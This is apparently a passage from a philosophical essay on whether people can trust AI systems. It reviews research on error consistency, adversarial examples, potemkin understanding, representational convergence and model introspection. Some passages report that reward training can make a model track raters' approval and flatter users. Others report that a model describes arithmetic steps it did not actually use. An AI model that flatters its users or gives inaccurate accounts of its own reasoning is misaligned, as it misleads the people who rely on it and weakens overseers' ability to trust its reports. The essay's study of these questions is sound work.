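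She cannot show it by pointing to the function alone. Graham argues against Burge's assumption that whatever has a function performs it reliably in normal conditions. Rabbits' mechanisms for detecting danger may make them run more often when no predator is near than when one is. Detecting danger is still the function of these mechanisms, and they keep enough rabbits alive. Similarly, a baseball player who bats over .350 is among the best in the league but still fails more often than he succeeds. So even if a system has the function of giving true answers, it may not usually give them.

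An AI system may not be trained to make true statements. Developers adjust language models partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and Reynolds observes that a model can then track the raters' approval accurately while its statements become less true. A system that flatters its users may therefore be doing what it was trained to do.

The natural way to meet these objections is to examine the machine's performance, but that makes the function argument rely on a track record. Ann may trust the machine only after she establishes that it does the job, and her trust in herself is then no longer a premise.

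Reynolds's work suggests that there is more to learn about a system's function than its score. The central idea is corrective control, which a system and its surrounding tools and people have when they can detect and repair a new error. They need information about the matter, a way to register a mismatch, and a check that doesn't simply repeat the original error. The mismatch must also be specific enough to guide a response, and the response must come in time and improve the answer. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when it drifts, while everyone ignores the alerts. Only the response is missing, so the reading isn't corrected. A language model that runs the code it has written, reads the error message and revises the code meets all the conditions, at least for errors that running the code can expose.

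Knowing this much about a system could help someone predict where else it will succeed. Reynolds expects that giving a medical system access to records will improve its answers about published guidelines much more than its answers to questions that need a new measurement from the patient. A percentage from past tests alone would not show this difference. But these are only predictions, and Reynolds says they fail if simpler measures of the information available to a system forecast new cases equally well. People would therefore still have to test the system, though the best version of the function argument gives them a better idea of what to test.

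### Formed by human writing

Foley's influence route might seem to include language models without any claim about function, since much of what formed Ann's opinions also formed theirs. Ann trusts opinions she got from other people's words. Nearly everything a model has learned also comes from other people's words, so it looks arbitrary for her to trust her own opinions and not the model's.

Foley infers from the reliability of Ann's opinions that the people who shaped them are reliable. The inheritance argument is similar, but it then infers from those people's reliability that a language model trained on their writing is reliable too. The model is like another pupil of Ann's teachers, and good teachers can have bad pupils. The argument therefore also needs the premise that training passes on the reliability of the writing along with its style.

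Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people write things for many reasons other than their being true. Reynolds distinguishes between past writing merely shaping a model and the more valuable case in which the model preserves the effects of people correcting their claims against the facts. Someone who misreads an instrument and later publishes a correction leaves a trace of the second kind. Dense propaganda can leave traces that last just as long, but party discipline or success in persuading an audience shaped its wording. A model that has learned from propaganda has inherited something from human beings, but that inheritance is not a reason to believe the model.

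Graham makes the same point more generally by comparing testimony with memory. Memory is reliable only if what went into it was true, since it preserves false beliefs as faithfully as true ones. Training has the same weakness, and it also preserves some things better than others. Reynolds expects it to keep the general patterns of a subject better than particular records, so that a model can handle a well-documented field competently and still invent the quotations, identifiers and lists of authors that a reader would need to check its claims.

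Ann's education was also mixed. She grew up among advertisements and family legends, and some of her teachers were wrong. If a mixed education disqualified a source, she would have to distrust herself. This reply has some force, and there is evidence that a model trained on sequences can learn facts as well as habits of phrasing. Reynolds cites Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from records of moves alone. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its outputs changed. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the sequence of moves fully determines the position, while most writing determines far less about the world.

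Developers can also improve what a model inherits by training it against unit tests or a proof checker, which reward correct results rather than popular ones. Reynolds accepts that this training passes on corrections made against an independent standard, provided the test is adequate. The benefit is limited to what the test covers, and a model that has learned arithmetic this way still cannot determine whether today's figure is right.

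The inheritance argument is therefore strongest where writing is plentiful and stable and other people have corrected it against the facts. It is weak for recent events, obscure sources and local conditions, such as those at Ann's station. A language model trained on every published description of the station may describe the north exit accurately but be wrong about whether it is open this morning. Ben can walk over and look. A model with a current feed from the station's cameras might do as well as Ben, but the reason to believe it would then be the feed, not anything it inherited from human writing.

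## Experiments on whether machines make the same mistakes as people

When the other mind is a machine, experimenters can partly test Foley's premise that its faculties are broadly like Ann's. Equal scores on the same questions are weak evidence of likeness. If Ann and a machine both say that a picture shows a boat, they may agree only because it does show one. The truth can't explain why both get the same picture wrong, and one likely explanation is that they process pictures in similar ways.

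*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best models tested in June 2026 were about as good as adults in their twenties and thirties at telling AI-made portraits from real ones, but that the models made different mistakes. Some models favoured one of the two answers more heavily than any person did, and their stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

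### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to measure shared mistakes, which they call error consistency. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often this would happen if each judge kept the same accuracy but their mistakes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases, 0 means their mistakes overlap as much as chance would predict, and a negative value means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

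If two judges each get 80 out of 100 pictures right and their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect both to be right on 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so expected agreement is 0.68. If they are instead both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, observed agreement is 0.84, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The judges share three times as many mistakes as we would expect by chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two judges are equally accurate, kappa can be interpreted as the share of cases on which the second judge copies the first, answering independently on the rest. In this example, the second judge would copy the first on half the cases.

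The measure doesn't take into account which wrong answer each judge gives, so calling a cat a dog and calling it a clock count as the same mistake. Kappa may also be high because some pictures are hard for any judge, such as those obscured by thick fog, and not because the two judges are alike. Researchers therefore compare the kappa for a person and a machine with the kappa for two people who judged the same pictures. Even a high kappa would not prove that two systems work alike. Geirhos and his co-authors treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and mention Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps.

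Kappa is also hard to interpret when one judge is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a person gets 80 per cent right and a machine 95 per cent, and the person makes every mistake the machine makes. Their mistakes overlap as much as possible, but observed agreement is 0.85, expected agreement is 0.77, and kappa is only about 0.35. If the machine gets 99 per cent right, kappa can be at most about 0.08. A low kappa for a very accurate machine may therefore reflect its accuracy more than how it works.

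### People and image classifiers

In 2020 the usual image classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass learned filters over a picture and performed as well as people on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen of these networks with people, mainly on pictures unlike the ones the networks had trained on. Ten people saw line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures of one object with the surface texture of another. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then picked one of sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair.

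On the pictures with borrowed textures, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of only 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. Networks that scored higher on ordinary photographs did not make more human-like errors on these pictures or on the line drawings. The borrowed textures probably exaggerate the difference, because people go almost entirely by shape and the networks of that time relied heavily on texture. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the more accurate networks did make more human-like errors.

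A larger study a year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), collected 85,120 responses from 90 people and tested 52 models on 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, but their mistakes had become more human-like on only five: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, borrowed textures and blurred pictures. On the other twelve, which included rotated pictures and pictures with false colours, even models that were more accurate than people still made very different mistakes from them.

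The 2021 study also suggests that error patterns depend heavily on a system's training data. Two networks with different designs, trained on the same photographs, had a kappa of 0.68 on line drawings. Two networks with the same design, one trained on photographs and the other on pictures repainted in various styles, had a kappa of 0.10. Shared errors may therefore come from a similar education rather than similar faculties. Kappa doesn't distinguish between the two, which Foley treats as separate grounds for trust.

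Klein and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of the figures from the 2021 data. They still found a gap between people and machines, but the samples were too small to establish most of the differences between models. With 400 trials, the margin of uncertainty around a kappa can span 0.2, about as large as the gap between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each judge.

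Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, traced much of the remaining gap to fine detail in the pictures. Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, had made the most human-like errors of any system, and some researchers credited this to its learning to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When they slightly blurred the pictures shown to OpenCLIP, an ordinary classifier trained on captioned images, its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without any retraining.

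| Judge compared with people | Error consistency | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 | 72% | Wolff and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 56% | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images | 0.17 | 83% | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | 0.28 | 71% | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% | Wolff and colleagues |
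| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% | Wolff and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% | Wolff and colleagues |

Their explanation is that people never had the fine detail. The eye's optics and the early stages of vision filter it out, especially in a glimpse of a fifth of a second, so blurring gives the machine roughly the information the viewers had. But blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, and some of the rise in kappa may come from that drop. Wolff and colleagues calculate that kappa with these viewers could reach at most 0.674, for a machine that was right 67 per cent of the time, and that it must fall towards zero as a machine approaches perfect accuracy. They add that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't quite follow, since a machine could use the same features with fewer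 lapses.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine get it wrong, often so slightly that a person doesn't notice. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. People don't make this mistake, so it seems to be good evidence that the classifier recognizes images differently from the way people do. Whether it is also evidence that the classifier is defective is disputed.

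Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the classifier is responding to real patterns in photographs. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict the correct label very well, but people can't make sense of them and tiny changes can disrupt them. In one experiment, they altered pictures until a classifier gave each one a new label, then recorded the new label as if it were correct. To a person, the resulting collection is full of dogs marked "cat". A new network trained only on this collection could still classify ordinary photographs it had never seen. The visible dogs can't have taught it to recognise cats, so it must have learned from the patterns people can't see. When the researchers instead removed such patterns from the training pictures, the network became harder to fool but less accurate.

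If this is right, Ann might be refusing to trust a machine because it detects patterns she doesn't. But the philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), argues that some of these patterns may be artifacts of the way a system processes its data. A lens flare in a photograph is one such artifact. Someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was, but someone who takes it for an object in the sky will be misled. A pattern can therefore predict well across a million photographs without anyone knowing whether it is safe to rely on in the next batch. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of such artifacts before they can say which are worth using.

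Other evidence suggests that people can sometimes pick up the patterns a machine responds to. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people such images and asked them to guess which label a machine had given. For most of the images, people chose the machine's label more often than chance, and they improved with practice, though they could not decipher some images. But guessing how a machine will label an image is different from seeing the image that way, just as a parent can predict a child's mistake without being tempted to make it.

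The dispute may arise partly because the term "adversarial example" covers two different things. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes samples that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one trained network. Ilyas and colleagues' account fits the first kind, and the older view that adversarial examples expose defects fits the second. The machine doesn't see as Ann does in either case, so she can't base her trust in it on similarity to herself. But where the patterns are real, its record on ordinary photographs is not due to chance.

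### Firestone on performance and competence

In "Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons" (2020), Chaz Firestone, a psychologist who studies perception, warned against drawing conclusions about what machines can do from differences between their test results and people's. He applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. For example, a tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, his main reason for caution about machines is that experimenters often administer a task differently to people and to machines, which may produce the difference in results.

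With Wolff and colleagues' blurred pictures, part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from a difference between what reached the classifier and what got through the human eye. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives another example. An earlier team had cropped photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, people's success rate fell abruptly, by 0.71 on average, while machines' fell by only 0.14 on the same crops. The team concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked, but it had chosen the crops by finding the point where people fail. Funke and colleagues point out that when researchers used crops chosen by where a machine failed, the machine's success rate fell fairly sharply and people's fell only slightly.

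Firestone's warning makes it harder to infer that a machine lacks a faculty, but it doesn't always give Ann a reason to trust the machine. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, on which three people averaged 96.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent. Perhaps these models could count regions if they were able to look back and forth over a picture as people do, but that doesn't help Ann if she needs the regions counted today. Their underlying competence matters more if she is considering using them under conditions different from the test, because a failure caused by the test conditions may disappear when those conditions change.

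### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask what a good exam result shows about a language model. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a couple of well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. An examiner can therefore conclude from a dozen correct answers that a student understands a concept with thousands of possible applications.

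Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts all relevant examples into correct and incorrect ones, and they treat one interpretation as right. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions on which any person who misinterprets the concept would make at least one mistake, so a person who answers them all correctly must have the right interpretation. But a model might misinterpret the concept in a way no person would, and it could then answer every keystone question correctly while getting other questions wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages said to have been only façades. They conclude that a test made for people measures a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do.

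That condition is slightly stronger than the argument needs. A model could have misunderstandings completely unlike a person's and the exam would still work, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on at least one question. But the argument does show that nobody can assume this, because the examiner chose the questions to catch human errors. To choose questions that catch a model's errors, the examiner would need to know what those errors are like.

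To find out whether potemkins actually occur, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 27% |
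| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing, which would get half of those questions right, scores 1. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme. The researchers also asked models to produce examples of concepts and later to judge them. On average, about 11 per cent of the judgments conflicted with what the model had set out to produce. This suggests that at least some of the failures come from inconsistency rather than from a stable but unusual idea of the concept.

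The weakest part of the study is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who could define these concepts would not make these mistakes, but they didn't give the same tasks to a comparison group of people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) cite findings that people who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes classify 798 as odd, and that many who classify it correctly still say it is "less even" than 400. So being able to define a concept apparently doesn't guarantee that a person will apply it correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this objection with a stricter test that also required several correct classifications, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

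The seven models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, so these rates are not reliable estimates for the models of late 2026. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the finding as one of several signs that language models' understanding is real but uneven. Another is the reversal curse, in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent.

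The argument about exams matters for the wider question even if the rates have fallen. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's score on a sample of exam questions predicts its score on similar questions, even if the model is unlike people. But the model must be like people for its score to show that it has the broader abilities the exam is meant to test. When Ann hires an accountant who has passed the professional exams, she relies on both the score and her belief that the accountant has the kind of mind the exams were designed for. With a machine that got the same score, she can rely only on the score unless she has evidence that it makes the same kinds of mistakes as accountants.

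### Where language models do err like people

There is some evidence that machines make the same mistakes as people. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short puzzles about everyday events. Both groups did well when soup was on the stove and somebody turned the stove on, but much worse when the soup was on the table, often failing to answer that it would get colder. People averaged only 71 per cent, and a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same puzzle again, so inattention is not the whole explanation. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose results best matched people's, did worse on the same categories of puzzle as they did, with a correlation of 0.89.

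In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied what kinds of mistakes people and machines made, which kappa does not measure. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they searched for a small change to the correct rule that produced exactly that answer, and found one for about half of the wrong answers from both people and machines. Both tended to adopt rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. People's partial rules most often fitted the examples shown first, and this tendency was weaker in machines. The method can only identify mistaken rules that are close to the correct one, so the other half of the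 wrong answers may be less alike.

Both studies count against the idea that machines' mistakes are always unlike people's, but they don't show that the more human-like machine is the better one to trust. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above people, but their answers resembled people's less than Gemma-4-12b's did, which scored 61 per cent. If Ann had treated likeness as a sign of reliability here, she would have chosen a less accurate model.

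### Whether a likeness carries over to new tasks

Calculating error consistency requires knowing which answers were right. Anyone who has a kappa for a machine therefore also knows how often it was right on those questions, and can use that to judge whether to trust it on more questions of the same kind. Shared errors could still help Ann with questions of a different kind, if similarity on the tested questions gave her reason to expect similarity on the others.

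The evidence for this is not encouraging. In the 2021 study, the models' errors became more human-like on sketches and silhouettes but not on rotated pictures, even though people and models named the same sixteen kinds of object in both cases. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models reproduce much of the order of difficulty that people find in exam questions, but that the match varies widely between exam subjects. On a national exam in Brazil with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently made the questions look easier than people find them.

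The similarity between a model's mistakes and people's may also disappear in the next model. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes on any given test, which leaves researchers with less evidence of how the models work. Researchers can use harder questions, but then they may be comparing expert-level machines with people who are mostly guessing.

Knowing why two systems make the same mistakes would allow better predictions than knowing how often they do. For vision, Wolff and colleagues' partial explanation is that people and blurred classifiers make similar mistakes because both lack fine detail. If so, the similarity should be strongest when people only glimpse an image and weaker when they have time to look around. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, partly because people then make too few mistakes to compare, many of them from lapses of attention.

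## Comparisons of the inner workings of machines and people

Similarity would help Ann most with questions that nobody has yet asked a machine. If she knew the machine reached its answers by the same internal steps as she does, she could expect it to succeed and fail roughly where she does, even on new questions. Researchers can now look for this similarity directly, because they can record everything that happens inside a neural network and a small part of what happens in a brain.

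### Comparing distances between items

When a network processes a picture of a cat, each of its units takes on a value, and the list of these values is the network's representation of the picture. A brain's representation is a pattern of activity across neurons. Nobody can compare the two number by number, because nobody knows which unit goes with which neuron, or whether any does. *Representational geometry* explains how representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing distances within each system:

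1. Choose some items and present them to both systems.
2. For each system, measure how far apart it places every pair of items. For a network, this can be the distance between two lists of values. For people, it can come from brain recordings or from their judgments of how alike two things are.
3. Write the two sets of distances as two lists in the same order.
4. Correlate the lists. According to *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), researchers use a rank correlation, which takes account only of the order of the distances. It therefore doesn't matter if the two systems use different scales.

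Here is a case with three items:

| Pair | Distance for people | Rank | Distance for the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Dog and car | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 2. For three distances, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8), or 0.5. Both systems put the cat and the dog closest together, and they differ only in which animal is further from a car. But three distances have only six possible orders, and half of them would give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so this result could easily be luck, and real studies need many more items.

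Even a reliable similarity score covers only part of how a system gets from a picture to an answer, because the analysis measures what the system treats as alike. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which are simple enough to study mathematically. Two of these networks can compute exactly the same function while the similarity between their representations varies unpredictably, unless some constraint forces each function to have a single pattern of distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that the score can also mislead when a few features dominate a network's representations, because the comparison then mostly reflects those features.

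### Do capable models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) uses distances of this kind to argue that neural networks are becoming more alike as they improve. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. The researchers hypothesize that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

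They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Each task a network must solve rules out some ways of representing the world, larger networks are better at finding the best way that remains, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. A network that learns which observations occur near each other will, under certain conditions, give two observations *a* and *b* the similarity

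log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ],

plus a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would produce, the logarithm is about 1.4. Now suppose every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The pictures then occur together just as often as the sentences do, so a network that sees only pictures and a network that reads only sentences arrive at the same similarities. Colours behave somewhat like this in practice. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the layout of colours that people perceive, both from which colours appear together in photographs and from how colour words appear together in text.

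Most sentences leave out much of what a picture shows, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. The measured match is also modest. For each item, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. Between vision and language models, this share reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. With about a thousand items, the share for unrelated models would be about 0.01, so the match is far above chance but still far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

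*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two faults in how researchers had measured convergence. On some measures, networks with more units per layer get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report only the most similar pair of layers, which raises the scores of networks with more layers because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both faults, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

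Most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. On one common measure of this kind, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. As models become more capable, they seem to grow more alike in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between items.

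Other critics object to inferring that models capture reality from the fact that they resemble one another. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. The shuffling test accounts for chance correlations, but it can't rule out that models share the biases of the people who chose the photographs and wrote the captions.

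### From other models to people

If the hypothesis were true of people as well as machines, it would give Ann a reason she has lacked so far to trust a machine that resembles a reliable mind. Huh and colleagues adapt Tolstoy's remark about families to say that strong models are all alike, but each weak model is weak in its own way. If there are few ways to be right and many ways to be wrong, a machine's resemblance to a reliable mind is evidence that the machine is reliable too, even on untested questions. But for Ann to use her own mind as the comparison, it would have to be close to what the machines are converging on. Similar designs, overlapping training data and the same kinds of hardware can make machines resemble one another without making them resemble her.

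*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) compared 43 neural networks with two macaques, using recordings from the monkeys' visual areas as they looked at 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object. For each pair of kinds, such as boats and cars, the researchers calculated how strongly the response of a monkey's neurons or a network's units to each picture favoured one kind over the other, then correlated these values across pictures. The correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys but averaged 0.29 between monkeys and networks. Networks that were more accurate on a standard set of photographs tended to be less like the monkeys.

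Nine more networks, which had extra training to resist adversarial examples, illustrate the problem for Ann. Those with similar training had a correlation of 0.69 with one another but only 0.27 with the monkeys. Models can become very alike without becoming any more like a primate brain. The comparison included only two monkeys, though, and no people.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a more favourable result with scans of human brains. They found that the parts of a network's representation that best match the brain are those that very different networks share. Fewer than ten of these shared dimensions were enough to preserve most of a network's similarity to the brain. This result and the less favourable one could both be right if people and machines share a core of broad distinctions but handle the details of particular pictures differently.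 For language, *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that larger models more closely match the brain activity of people listening to speech, but the improvement tends to level off among the largest models.

A single similarity score doesn't show how a machine and a person differ. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) used 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. It derived the same kind of choices from an image classifier's representations, then identified the properties that best explained each set. About 70 properties were enough in both cases. People relied mostly on what things are, such as food or technology. The classifier relied more on how things look, such as being round or green, and four other networks showed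 the same tendency. A judge that sorts by appearance may agree with Ann about ordinary objects but group a green toy with vegetables.

The best evidence that inner similarity to people matters in unfamiliar cases comes from an experiment that increased it. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate many more, and adjusted several vision models to fit them. One of these models had placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour or texture, but after the adjustment it placed them near other animals.

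The adjusted models were better at learning a category from one example in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test pictures showed different subgroups from the training pictures, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models tend to get wrong and people tend to get right. These are cases of distribution shift, where a model's accuracy on familiar pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. The results support treating similarity to people as a sign of reliability, at least for vision. However, the similarity was in how the models group things, and the researchers learned that it helped by testing the models on the unfamiliar pictures.

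### How a model adds, and how it describes adding

Two systems could arrange all their items identically and still calculate differently. To find the steps a model takes, researchers trace which internal activity leads to which and check the result by changing that activity. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One case was Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59.

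The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something similar in several other language models. Many units each followed a narrow rule, such as activating when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, and together these rules explained most of the models' correct answers. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general method or memorised sums.

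The difference matters most for sums the model hasn't been tested on. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so if Ann believed the model's description, she would have reason to trust it with numbers much longer than any it had added before. She would not have that reason if she knew the model used a collection of narrow rules. The description also makes the model seem more like her than it is, because it is the explanation a person would give, and the model was trained on many explanations written by people.

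Stated reasons can still be useful. Ann can check each step of the schoolbook explanation and conclude that the answer is 95, whatever happened inside the model, but she can't treat the explanation as evidence of how the model reached its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that when a user asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the model performs a new computation, which starts from that answer and need not involve whatever produced it. Ann can't find out how the model reached its answer by reading more explanations either. If an explanation leaves out something known to have influenced the answer, that influence may have played no part in the new computation, or it may have played a part that the explanation omits.

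### People misreport their reasons too

Ben's explanations have a similar weakness. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

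They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier had found to be no help. All of these people said the twirling had helped them and the swinging cord had not.

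Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgments by asking what would plausibly cause them, and are right when the plausible cause is the real one. They acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people misreport in ordinary life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking case concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. Someone may be aware of comparing the stockings and choosing one, but not know why that one appealed to them. This is a fair limit on the conclusion, but the practical problem remains, because we often want to know the causes when we ask for someone's reasons.

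A model's explanations of how it reached its answers can be wrong, but so can a person's, so it would be unfair to distrust the model for that reason alone. But Ann trusted Ben because she believed he has eyes, a memory and a human brain, not because of his account of how he thinks, and his mistake about the stockings doesn't affect that belief. She has no such belief about a language model, and its human-sounding explanations may be the main reason she sees it as similar to herself.

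### Testing whether models can introspect

Models' reports about themselves are sometimes more than guesswork. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study first released in 2025, tested models' reports about internal states that the experimenter had chosen. Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it received a request about bread, for example, and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for the concept of bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to identify the concept, and it had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own words.

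Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey warns that models may invent other details in their reports, such as how the thought felt.

In another experiment, which comes closer to asking for reasons, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered no. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it tended to answer yes. This suggests that its answer drew on a record of its earlier internal state. It also means that an experimenter could get the model to claim a word it hadn't chosen, much as Maier's subjects credited the wrong hint.

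Two studies from 2026 found the same ability in models whose internals are open to anyone. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that one model, before its training as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. Versions of another model from each stage of training showed that the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained it to prefer some answers over others. Learned habits of refusal also hid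 part of the ability.

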